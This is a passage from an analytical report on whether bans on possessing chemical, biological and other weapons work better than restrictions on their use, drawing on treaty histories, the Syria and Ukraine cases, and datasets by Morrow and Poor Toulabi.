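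### Did the ban fail or work?

The case that the convention failed rests on the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history. It grew while the convention was in force, even though the Soviet government had helped to write the text. The breach began when the convention took effect in 1975 and lasted until 1992, so the time to first breach was zero. Outsiders learned the programme's extent because Pasechnik defected during a trip to Paris.

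The argument that the convention has worked starts with how few states have biological weapons now. No government admits to having a biological arsenal or claims a right to one, and most known programmes have ended. Poor Toulabi finds that after the Cold War fewer states possessed chemical or biological weapons than at any time since the First World War. Guthrie credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared.

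The convention accounts for only part of the decline. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, and the United States gave up its own before negotiations had finished. Defeat ended Iraq's programme, and South Africa's ended along with the government that had wanted it. Poor Toulabi's figure combines biological and chemical weapons, and he names the Chemical Weapons Convention as an important cause of the decline. The figure also leaves out any programme that remains hidden.

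The convention's more plausible effect was to keep governments from restarting programmes they had abandoned. A government that wanted to restart one would have had to lie or withdraw publicly, and withdrawing would have given its neighbours reason to prepare. This probably helped restrain states that were only mildly tempted, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons badly and could lie safely.

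The convention therefore failed in the hardest case but probably succeeded in many easier ones. Neither result shows how well a possession ban with inspectors would have worked against Biopreparat. Whether the convention recovered from the Soviet breach is also uncertain. Yeltsin admitted the breach and banned the work, whereas Italy took sixty years to admit that it had gassed Ethiopia. But because the military institutes stayed closed, foreign governments still cannot establish whether the Soviet programme ended completely.

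## What changed when possession bans were added or abandoned

From 1928 to 1997, the main rule against chemical weapons was the Geneva Protocol, which restricted only their use. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) then added a possession ban with inspectors. With battleships, missiles and landmines, states gave up limits on possession that they had once accepted. Because the weapons themselves stayed much the same, these changes give some idea of what a possession ban adds, although a lot else was changing at the same time.

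### Chemical weapons before and after 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave its parties ten years to destroy their chemical weapons, with a possible extension to 2012. Eight states declared stocks. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, while Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria had far less. Russia and the United States both missed even the extended deadline. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). The convention had 193 members, and four countries had not joined.

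The number of states with chemical weapons fell too. In Poor Toulabi's dataset, 14 states had them in 1989, assuming that the four whose starting dates he could not establish had them by then. Nine still had them at the start of 1997, and four after 2010: Israel, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

Half of that decline came before the convention took effect. Iran, Iraq, Myanmar, South Africa and Yugoslavia all stopped between 1990 and 1993. Poor Toulabi treats possession as over once a state puts its stocks under international supervision, so China, India, South Korea and the United States count as stopping in 1997. Libya followed in 2004. France had given up its weapons in 1988 because it meant to join the future treaty, and the same motive may explain some of the early cases. It doesn't explain Iraq, which disarmed after losing a war, or Yugoslavia, whose officers hurriedly closed their programme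 as the country broke up. Poor Toulabi finds that no state has started a chemical weapons programme since the 1980s, so the weapons had stopped spreading before the ban existed.

These counts are probably incomplete. Albania isn't in the dataset, although it found 16 tonnes of chemical agent in a mountain bunker and destroyed them under inspection. Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* mentions a belief that some states keep secret reserves.

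| | Use restriction alone, 1928–1997 | Possession ban as well, since 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| States with chemical weapons | 14 in 1989, 9 at the start of 1997 | 4 after 2010 |
| Stocks destroyed under international inspection | Iraq's, after its defeat in 1991 | 72,304 tonnes |
| States that used lethal gas in war | Italy, Japan, Egypt, Iraq | Syria |
| Largest campaign | Iraq, over 101,000 munitions | Syria, more than 300 mostly small attacks |

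Fewer states have used lethal gas in war since April 1997 than in the 69 years before, but the later period is also much shorter. Four states used it in those 69 years, or about 0.058 a year. At that rate, one would expect about 1.7 new users (0.058 × 29.6) between April 1997 and the end of 2026. If users appear at random, the chance of seeing one or none is e^(−1.7) × (1 + 1.7), or about 49 per cent. One user is therefore roughly what might have been expected under the ban on use alone. There may also have been a second user, because the United States concluded in 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies.

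The destruction of the stocks is much better evidence for the convention. India is probably the clearest case. In 1992, India and Pakistan signed a declaration in which both denied having chemical weapons. When India joined the CWC, it declared about 1,000 tonnes, and it had destroyed them all by 2009. Its rivalry with Pakistan outlasted the Cold War, so a more peaceful world is a poor explanation. But India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and may have thought it no longer needed chemical weapons.

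### Syria before and after it joined

Syria joined the CWC in the middle of a war. Until then it had been bound by the Geneva Protocol, which it joined in 1968, but not by the CWC, so it could lawfully keep a stockpile of chemical weapons. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from about 300 to more than 1,400. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin and rockets but had no mandate to say who fired them. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, which blamed the rebels.

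The Geneva Protocol probably gave Syrian civilians no more protection from their own government than it had given Iraq's Kurds. The CWC does cover a government's chemical attacks on its own people. Syria joined it within weeks of the attack, under threat of American air strikes, and the convention took effect for Syria on 14 October 2013. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had carried away the last of them by June 2014.

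The gas attacks continued. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. About nine in ten came after the Ghouta attack. Most involved chlorine, which Syria could lawfully keep for purposes such as treating water.

Syria used gas more often after it joined the CWC, but no later attack killed nearly as many people as Ghouta. The deadliest, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killed more than 80. Syria must have either hidden some of its sarin ingredients or made more. A year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma.

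The loss of the declared stockpile probably explains much of the fall in deaths, because chlorine is far less deadly than sarin. American threats may also explain some of it. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack, which gave the Syrian government a reason to stick to chlorine and small attacks.

Investigators went further in assigning blame in Syria than in any earlier gas war. A joint UN-OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 the CWC's members, none of which has a veto, voted to let the OPCW assign blame itself, and its investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for the Douma attack. Together the two teams attributed at least nine attacks to the government. Syria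 and Russia rejected the findings.

In 2021 the members imposed a light penalty, suspending some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities agreed to help inspectors look for what his government had hidden.

### Poisonings and tear gas since 2017

Other governments have used nerve agents for murder. In February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared a chemical, which Malaysian authorities identified as VX, on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died within the hour. Most governments hold North Korea responsible, and it has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

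Russia has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the attacks attributed to it would breach the ban on possession as well as the ban on use. In March 2018 someone put a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury, England. Skripal, a former Russian spy, survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent. The OPCW, which implements the convention, confirmed the identity of the chemical. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and a British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation. OPCW laboratories also found a Novichok-type agent in samples from Alexei Navalny after he fell ill in Siberia in 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings.

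In Ukraine the dispute is mainly about CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use in war. Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical help. Its first report (OPCW, 2024) found CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. Its second (OPCW, 2025) covered nine samples and found CS in all the grenades tested. Ukrainians had collected the samples, but the OPCW's experts corroborated their account of how the samples were handled.

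For the third report, in June 2025, the OPCW (2025) team received seven samples, including the remains of a small attack drone. Euromaidan Press' *"Lilac" CS gas, outlawed since 1925, is now Russia's silent weapon* reports that these tests also found CS or related chemicals. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the second report did not identify who had used the gas.

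In November 2026 Ukraine sent the CWC's members its own investigation of an attack in September 2024. The investigation is the first to link CS to the Russian military, according to Associated Press findings summarised in Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The investigators had found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a grenade being dropped on Ukrainian troops. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, and that Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication.

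Ukraine says it has counted about 14,000 such incidents since 2022, and that troops needed medical care in 3,000 of them. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use CS to drive soldiers out of trenches so they can shoot them in the open. If so, the gas is making other weapons deadlier, as irritants did for Japanese infantry in China. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union have asked Russia to stop and called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators.

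Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. It claimed to have found smoke grenades containing chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent, in Ukrainian positions, and gave the OPCW material about them in July 2026, according to Российская газета's *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026). *Следствие везли* (Фенин, 2026) reports that Russia expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027. In 2024, the United States had accused Russia of using the same chemical.

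| Case | What international investigators established | What rests on national findings or allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 2013 | Sarin, delivered by rockets | Who fired them |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Sarin, released by the Syrian government | – |
| Douma, 2018 | Chlorine, dropped by the Syrian air force | – |
| Kuala Lumpur, 2017 | – | VX, and North Korea's responsibility |
| Salisbury, 2018, and Navalny, 2020 | Novichok-type nerve agents | Russia's responsibility |
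| Ukraine, 2024–26 | CS in samples from the front line | Russia's responsibility, the number of attacks, and all claims about chloropicrin |

Most of the chemical attacks since Syria joined the CWC have involved substances that states may lawfully own, such as chlorine and the tear gas CS. The convention bans possession of chemical weapons but only restricts how states use tear gas, and if Ukraine's count is even roughly right, Russia has broken that restriction thousands of times. Attacks with chemicals that no government may keep as weapons have been much rarer. This suggests removing the stocks did more to prevent attacks than forbidding their use. But chlorine and CS are also cheap, easy to get and hard to trace, so armies might have preferred them anyway.

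### Limits on possession that states left openly

Most agreements that limit possession let a party withdraw if it gives notice. No party has ever withdrawn from the CWC or BWC, although both require only about three months' notice. States have left or ended several other agreements.

| Agreement | Notice required | How it ended | Main reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 | Unequal limits on Japan's fleet | New battleships in Japan, Britain and the United States from 1937 |
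| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Three months | North Korea declared itself out in January 2003; the treaty continues | American threats | A nuclear test in October 2006 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Six months | The United States gave notice in February 2019 | A banned Russian missile | An American missile test within weeks, and Russian use in Ukraine from 2024 |
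| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 | Western support for Ukraine (for the suspension) | No agreed limits or inspections |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Six months, with no exit during a war | Five states left between December 2025 and February 2026; the treaty continues | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Plans to produce mines |

The Washington treaty limited the size and total tonnage of battleships. It allowed Britain and the United States equal fleets, and Japan one three-fifths the size. Japan's navy resented the ratio, and in 1934 the government demanded equality. That year its designers also secretly began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, though the treaty limit was 35,000. Britain started two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits expired, and Japan laid down the *Yamato* that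 November.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allows an unusually direct comparison because it contained both kinds of rule. Its limits on warships ended in 1936, along with the Washington treaty. Its restrictions on how submarines could attack had no expiry date, so they remained legally in force longer, but they collapsed in wartime.

The NPT has done far better. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that its early inspection system repeatedly missed secret facilities because it concentrated on the ones that states had declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb using such secret facilities. Even so, other governments discovered these programmes, or the states running them gave them up, before they produced a weapon. The stronger inspection system that followed has had no known major failure. Iraq, Libya and Iran worked secretly towards nuclear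 weapons while parties to the treaty, and none is known to have built one.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and inspectors soon suspected that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In December 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, it expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003, and argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea is the only country to have tested nuclear weapons since the 1990s (Vieluf, 2025, *Nuclear norms under pressure*).

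The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe violated the treaty. The United States, which also wanted to match China's missiles, gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August, sixteen days after the treaty ended. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile with a formerly banned range at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile did not carry a nuclear warhead.

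New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia refused to resume them, so in January 2023 the United States formally accused it of non-compliance for the first time. Russia suspended its participation the next month. Both governments promised to stay within the limits, but neither could properly check the other. The limits ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

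The Mine Ban Treaty forbids anti-personnel mines altogether, including storing them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and Finland on 10 January 2026. Poland's exit took effect on 20 February, according to Brussels Signal (2025). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. But only five of the 166 parties that Landmine Monitor (2025) counted left, and two other states joined in 2025.

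Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make anti-personnel mines. Finland destroyed more than a million after it joined the Ottawa Convention and now has to rebuild its stockpile, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lithuania and Finland to start domestic landmine production for themselves and Ukraine*. A Lithuanian minister spoke of needing tens of thousands or more. The Baltic states intend to lay mines only if fighting begins, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank.

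All five still belong to a 1996 protocol that lets states use mines under certain rules, such as keeping records of minefields. They have therefore gone from a possession ban to a conditional use rule. Russia belongs to the same protocol, and its conduct in Ukraine gives little reason to trust the protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and links the toll to new use, production and acquisition. The withdrawals can hardly have contributed to that figure, since none took effect before the last days of the year.

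### What else changed

States tend to ban weapons they value little, so some of the disarmament that follows a ban would have happened anyway, and some of the rearmament that follows a ban's abandonment had already become likely. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore overstates the effect of adding or abandoning a ban.

The main difficulty in judging how much the possession ban reduced chemical stockpiles is that the Cold War was ending at about the same time. An American law of 1985 had already required the destruction of most of the old stockpile, partly because the munitions were ageing. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. That agreement never took effect, but it shows that both wanted to get rid of most of their chemical weapons before the CWC existed. The convention added a reason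 to destroy the rest and inspectors to confirm it.

The military value of these weapons also changed, falling for gas and rising for mines. By the 1990s, rich armies had precision bombs that could do much of what their planners had once wanted gas for, and protective suits had made gas less useful against well-equipped troops. Mines became more attractive after 2022. ICDS credits dense Russian minefields with helping to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and the five states that left the mine ban treaty all border Russia or its ally Belarus. Countries further away had seen the same fighting but stayed in, so the threat at the border evidently mattered more than any general loss of faith in the treaty.

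Comparing states at the same point in time removes the effect of changes over time. Of the four states that Poor Toulabi lists as still having chemical weapons after 2010, Israel, North Korea and Syria were outside the CWC, and only Russia was inside. Egypt, which he lists as still pursuing them, was also outside. This pattern could mean that the convention works, or that states joined only if they no longer wanted chemical weapons. Syria helps separate these explanations because it joined under pressure. It gave up most of its stockpile but kept using gas, so the convention seems to have reduced its stockpile more than its willingness to use chemical weapons.

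### Whether lawful exit is a weakness

A withdrawal clause has dangers. A state can use the benefits of membership, such as foreign nuclear technology, to prepare for a breakout (a quick move from compliance to a usable weapon), then leave once it is ready. It also loses less by leaving than by cheating, because it can claim to have followed the rules. One state's exit may also encourage others to leave. The Baltic states and Poland jointly announced plans to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland followed within weeks.

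When a state withdraws from a possession ban, the other parties get a warning. Japan gave two years' notice, and its largest new battleship was not ready until the war had begun. North Korea gave almost no notice, but nearly four years passed between its withdrawal and its first nuclear test. Breaches of a use restriction give no such warning. The Geneva Protocol has no withdrawal clause and no state has left it, but Italy and Iraq used gas while they were parties. Counting withdrawals would therefore miss these breaches.

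Advance warning that a state is leaving a treaty helps only if other governments act on it. When Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, Britain and the United States responded by building battleships of their own. After North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, years of talks failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

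A legal right to withdraw also doesn't stop states from cheating in secret. By the American account, Russia broke the INF Treaty for years before the United States left it, and North Korea had hidden nuclear work long before it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. In both cases the formal exit exposed an earlier failure. By contrast, the five states that withdrew from the mine ban had complied with it, and they explained their decisions and waited out the six-month notice period.

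The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't let a country leave while it is fighting a war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the text allows no suspension. ICDS describes intensive Ukrainian use of anti-personnel mines, while Landmine Monitor reports only indications of new use. If Ukraine did lay them, the ban on wartime exit didn't prevent their use, and Ukraine violated a treaty it could otherwise have left lawfully. ICDS argues that the exit rule also encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave early, while they lawfully could. Anyone drafting exit terms for a weapons or AI agreement would have to weigh that effect against the wish to hold parties to their promises in a crisis.

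Whether a state leaves a treaty openly or stays and cheats seems to depend a good deal on how acceptable others find the weapon. Finland could justify leaving the mine ban to its voters and allies by saying it needed mines against Russia. Syria could not have justified sarin that way, so it stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention and lied. No state has left the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, and even their worst violators remained members.

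## Counts across wars and weapons programmes

Many cases in weapons control are famous because a rule failed. A war in which both sides left their gas in storage gets less attention than Ypres, so a list of famous cases may make rules look weaker than they are. Several political scientists have tried to avoid this bias by scoring every interstate war, or every weapons programme, in the same way.

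### Morrow's scores for the laws of war

James Morrow of the University of Michigan and Hyeran Jo built the main dataset on conduct in war. Morrow describes it in draft book chapters in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a collection from a New York University law seminar. The dataset covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each entry records how one state treated one enemy on one issue, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate entries. Morrow dropped pairs that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria in that war, and merged armies that served under a single command.

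Coders gave each entry a score from 1 to 4 for how serious the violations were and another for how frequent they were. Morrow multiplied the two scores and grouped the results into four levels of compliance.

| Level | What it means | Share of 947 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | No reported violations | 41% |
| High compliance | Minor violations, or infrequent major ones | 32% |
| Low compliance | Frequent major violations, but some respect for the rule | 21% |
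| Noncompliance | Major violations so frequent that the rule no longer matters | 6% |

Of the eight issues Morrow compared, chemical and biological warfare had the best record, followed by ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners of war and, last, civilians. After he controlled for other influences, the gap between the first and the last was about one level, as large as any effect he found.

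His explanation is that soldiers cannot use chemical weapons unless their commanders issue them, whereas anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner or a civilian. Ships and aircraft fall in between because officers control them. When soldiers can break a rule on their own, the enemy can't easily tell whether the soldiers' government ordered a violation, and may retaliate for one the government was trying to stop.

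The ranking supports this explanation surprisingly well. No treaty on aerial bombing ever took effect, yet bombing ranked above the treatment of prisoners, which detailed treaties cover. But central control explains only why soldiers did not use gas without orders, not why governments gave no such orders, and in the First World War they did give them. Morrow's statistical model greatly underestimates how badly Britain and Germany behaved with gas in that war. He also did not measure how useful each weapon was, so a government that thought gas worthless gets the same score as one that very much wanted to use it but held back.

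His coding probably overstates compliance with the gas rules too. If the specialist histories reported no use of chemical or biological weapons by a state, the coders rated it fully compliant. They assumed that any state could have made such weapons, even if it had none. But they left out states without an air force when they coded bombing.

The size of this effect is hard to know, but the raw numbers give some idea. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* (Allison and Herzog, 2019) reports 222 entries on chemical and biological warfare, of which 173 show no violations, 32 show some, and 17 have no score. Full compliance is 173 out of 205 scored entries, or 84 per cent. If only 50 of the 173 compliant states had gas to use, and the others were left out, the figure would fall to 50 out of 82, or 61 per cent.

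### What ratification adds

In Morrow's raw figures, states that had ratified a treaty behaved hardly any better than states that had not. He then used a statistical model to separate the effect of ratification from those of the issue, the type of government, the balance of power and the enemy's behaviour. When both sides had ratified, each responded in kind to the other's conduct 28 to 162 per cent more strongly than in the other cases, depending on which case he compared. Reciprocal responses were weakest when the state whose conduct he was measuring had ratified and its enemy had not.

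That range measures how strongly states responded to each other's violations, and the effect on compliance itself was smaller. Full compliance was somewhat more likely when both sides had ratified. Morrow attributes this to deterrence, since each side could expect the other to respond to violations in kind. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), an earlier article by Morrow, also found that joint ratification strengthens reciprocity.

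Some of his simpler tables point the other way. When he measured the gap between the two sides' compliance, reciprocity was about equally strong whether both or neither had ratified, and weakest when only one had. He attributes this to differences in how clear the violations were. When both had ratified, 84 per cent of the cases with violations involved clear breaches of the law, compared with half when neither had. Among cases of similar legal clarity, joint ratification again went with stronger reciprocity in almost every comparison. The link between joint ratification and stronger reciprocity is plausible, but it depends on which comparison one makes.

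Joint ratification seems to have worked mainly by preventing the first violation on the four issues, including gas, where individual soldiers have least room to break the rules. Both sides complied fully in 59 of 104 cases (57 per cent) when both had ratified, and in 44 of 119 (37 per cent) when neither had. Once violations had begun on these issues, joint ratification made no difference. This pattern fits a contract like the Geneva Protocol, which lapses between two enemies when one breaks it, but it would also appear if states mostly ratified rules they already meant to keep.

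Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more than democracies that had not, but ratification alone made little difference among other governments. Non-democracies that had entered reservations committed slightly more violations than those that had not. Morrow takes their reservations as a sign that they did not intend to comply fully. This difference is small and is based on all the treaties together, so it does not show that no-first-use reservations weakened the Geneva Protocol.

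Morrow also checked whether unusually bad conduct by one side on one issue went with unusually bad conduct by its enemy on a different issue, which bears on whether a rule about one weapon can survive when other rules collapse. Of 28 correlations, five were statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five ran opposite to the expected direction. States apparently did not routinely answer bombing with gas, or the sinking of ships with the murder of prisoners. The main European powers likewise kept to the rule on gas in the Second World War while they burned each other's cities.

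### The dispute over how many states had programmes

Morrow's data cover only conduct in war, so they omit secret arsenals that nobody uses. To study possession, researchers have to count weapons programmes, and the two main counts differ widely. Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang published the first in 2014. Poor Toulabi then went back to the original source of each allegation and compiled a new dataset.

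| | Horowitz and Narang, 1945–2000 | Poor Toulabi, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued chemical weapons | 33 states | 17 |
| Possessed chemical weapons | 31 | 18 |
| Pursued biological weapons | 16 | 10 |
| Possessed biological weapons | 11 | 6 |

The starting date accounts for part of the difference. Seven of Horowitz and Narang's 31 chemical possessors, including Germany and Japan, drop out in 1945. The rest comes mostly from definitions and sources. According to Poor Toulabi, Horowitz and Narang never defined "pursuit" or "possession", and they preferred American government claims when sources disagreed. They listed Afghanistan as pursuing chemical weapons, although according to one of their own sources it was highly unlikely to have any chemical warfare capability. The main allegation against Afghanistan was that it had let Soviet forces use gas there. They counted China as a possessor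 until 2000 because its industry could have made chemical weapons quickly. They also counted Iraq as a possessor until 2000, although they cited the American report that found it had destroyed its stockpile in 1991.

Poor Toulabi counts a state as pursuing a weapon once its leaders decide to start a programme to produce it, or once there is evidence of such work. He counts the state as possessing the weapon once its leaders decide to produce and stockpile it, or once there is evidence that this is happening. He also added programmes that the earlier count had missed, such as Israel's biological weapons and Canada's work on both kinds. He gives less weight to government claims that nobody can check, though some of those may be true. He warns that weak evidence for a programme does not prove there was none, and he lists China's biological weapons status as unknown.

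How often the Biological Weapons Convention appears to have failed depends greatly on the dataset. Sixteen states had biological weapons programmes at some point after the convention took effect in March 1975, according to Horowitz and Narang's dates. Poor Toulabi's dates give seven, not all of which were bound by the convention.

| State | Programme after March 1975, by Poor Toulabi's dates | Position under the convention |
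|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | Throughout, to 2010 or later | Party from 1975 |
| South Africa | 1981–93 | Party from 1975 |
| North Korea | Throughout, to 2010 or later | Outside until 1987, then a party |
| Iraq | Until 1978, then 1985–91 | Signatory; ratified in 1991 |
| Egypt | Throughout, to 2010 or later | Signatory |
| Israel | Throughout, to 2010 or later | Outside |
| Rhodesia | 1976–79 | Outside; few governments recognised it as a state |

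Three of the seven states were parties to the treaty while they had a programme, two had signed but not ratified it, and two had not signed it. The evidence is uneven, since Russia has admitted the Soviet programme but North Korea denies having one.

The convention looks more effective when judged by programmes' starting dates than by the total. Three of these states, Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq, began or restarted a biological programme after March 1975, and only South Africa was a party at the time. The Soviet Union and North Korea already had programmes when they joined. Most of the known failures therefore involved parties that kept existing programmes, which suggests that the convention was better at discouraging new programmes than at ending old ones.

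Five states began biological weapons programmes between 1946 and March 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and three began or restarted them between then and 2010. These numbers are too small to prove that the underlying rate fell, because a drop at least this large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time if the rate had stayed the same.

### Norms, deterrence and the decline of gas

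In 2019 Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar used Morrow and Jo's data to test whether deterrence or a norm against gas better explained why states that had chemical weapons rarely used them on each other. They broke each war into years to follow changes in the norm and in each side's capabilities. They concluded that norms explained non-use better, but called their two measures of the norm's strength experimental.

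Allison and Herzog object first to the count. Kovačević and colleagues had written of 222 cases of chemical weapons use, but 222 was the number of entries that Morrow and Jo had examined. Only 29 met the threshold for a confirmed violation. Six of these were not cases of chemical weapons use. They included the use of expanding bullets and a German gas attack that, according to the cited source, never happened. The remaining 23 come from just four wars, and 18 of them are from the First World War. The only two after 1945 are Iraq's use against Iran and Iran's later use against Iraq.

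The 18 entries from the First World War are a serious problem for any statistical test because they are not independent decisions. The same few governments were allied with or responding to each other. Without those entries, only five remain to separate the effect of norms from that of deterrence. The timing makes the problem worse. Most gas use came early in the century, so almost anything that increased afterwards will look like a cause of the decline, including masks, armoured vehicles and accurate bombs as well as treaties against gas.

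Allison and Herzog also think the test left out the most obvious rival explanation, that gas was no longer useful. Gas works best on people who are crowded together, unable to move and unprotected. Modern armies spread out, travel in vehicles and carry protective equipment. The Iran–Iraq War was an exception, with static fronts and massed infantry attacks, and it was the one modern war between states in which both sides used gas. They claim only that this evidence cannot settle whether norms were important.

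Kovačević and colleagues had already addressed some of these objections in the original study. They limited their claim to wars between states, planned to study civil wars later, and called for case studies alongside the statistics. Allison and Herzog agree about the case studies. But the narrower claim still rests on the same four wars.

The restriction to wars between states also leaves out most recent use. Allison and Herzog listed each user's first confirmed chemical attack in every conflict from 1900 to 2019. They found that use in civil wars had continued into this century and that most attacks since the 1940s had been on civilians. GPPi's *The Specter of Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* has since raised the count for Syria alone to 349 incidents. Morrow's data would exclude all of these incidents even if he extended it to the present, because they took place in a civil war.

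### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

Nuclear non-use is harder to analyse because there have been no failures since 1945 to compare with the successes. Analysts can still estimate how high the risk could have been without making 81 years of non-use unlikely.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack was the same each year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is then (1 − *p*)^81. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only one time in twenty:

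(1 − *p*)^81 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036

The record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 3.6 per cent, so it is not enough to establish that the norm is safe. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next 50 years would be 1 − (1 − 0.036)^50, or about 84 per cent.

The same 81 years are also compatible with a yearly risk close to zero, and 3.6 per cent is the top of the range rather than the best estimate. A common way to get a single figure is to treat every value of *p* as equally likely beforehand and then update on the 81 years. That gives a risk of about 1.2 per cent for the next year and 38 per cent for the next 50. These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption, and someone who began with more confidence in deterrence or the taboo would get lower ones.

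Waiting for more evidence will not help much, because the world would need about 3,000 years without a nuclear attack to bring the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent a year.

The assumption of constant risk is also wrong, since the danger was surely greater during the Cuban missile crisis than in 1995. If the risk varies, we can learn something from the calculation about the average past risk, but little about the risk in the next crisis.

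The record looks even less informative when counted in wars instead of years. Nuclear states fought enemies without nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam, the Middle East in 1973, the Falklands, the Gulf and Ukraine. If those six wars were the only real tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of nuclear use would be 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39 per cent per war. With 20 such wars it would be 14 per cent. The documents on why leaders held back are therefore better evidence than the length of the record.

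### Which comparisons the numbers allow

Morrow's data can rank rules about conduct in war, and the rule against chemical and biological warfare ranks first, partly because of how the data were coded. Poor Toulabi's data can show whether the number of states with a weapon rose or fell over time. No dataset scores use restrictions and possession bans on one scale. Morrow's unit of analysis is a state's conduct towards an enemy in a war, while Poor Toulabi's is a weapons programme, which may last through decades of peace.

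A comparison done by hand shows how much the choice of counting unit matters. The table below includes only breaches between parties to the Geneva Protocol and the two biological programmes that are not seriously disputed. It treats the Soviet programme as ending in 1992.

| Way of counting | Geneva Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that broke it | 2 (Italy and Iraq) | 2 (Soviet Union and South Africa) |
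| Combined years in breach | About 6 | About 29 |
| Known deaths | Thousands | At least 66, from the Sverdlovsk leak |

The two treaties have had the same number of offenders, though the Protocol is nearly twice as old. Offenders spent far more years in breach of the convention, but breaches of the Protocol killed far more people. If North Korea's programme is real, the convention has a third offender and at least 23 more years in breach.

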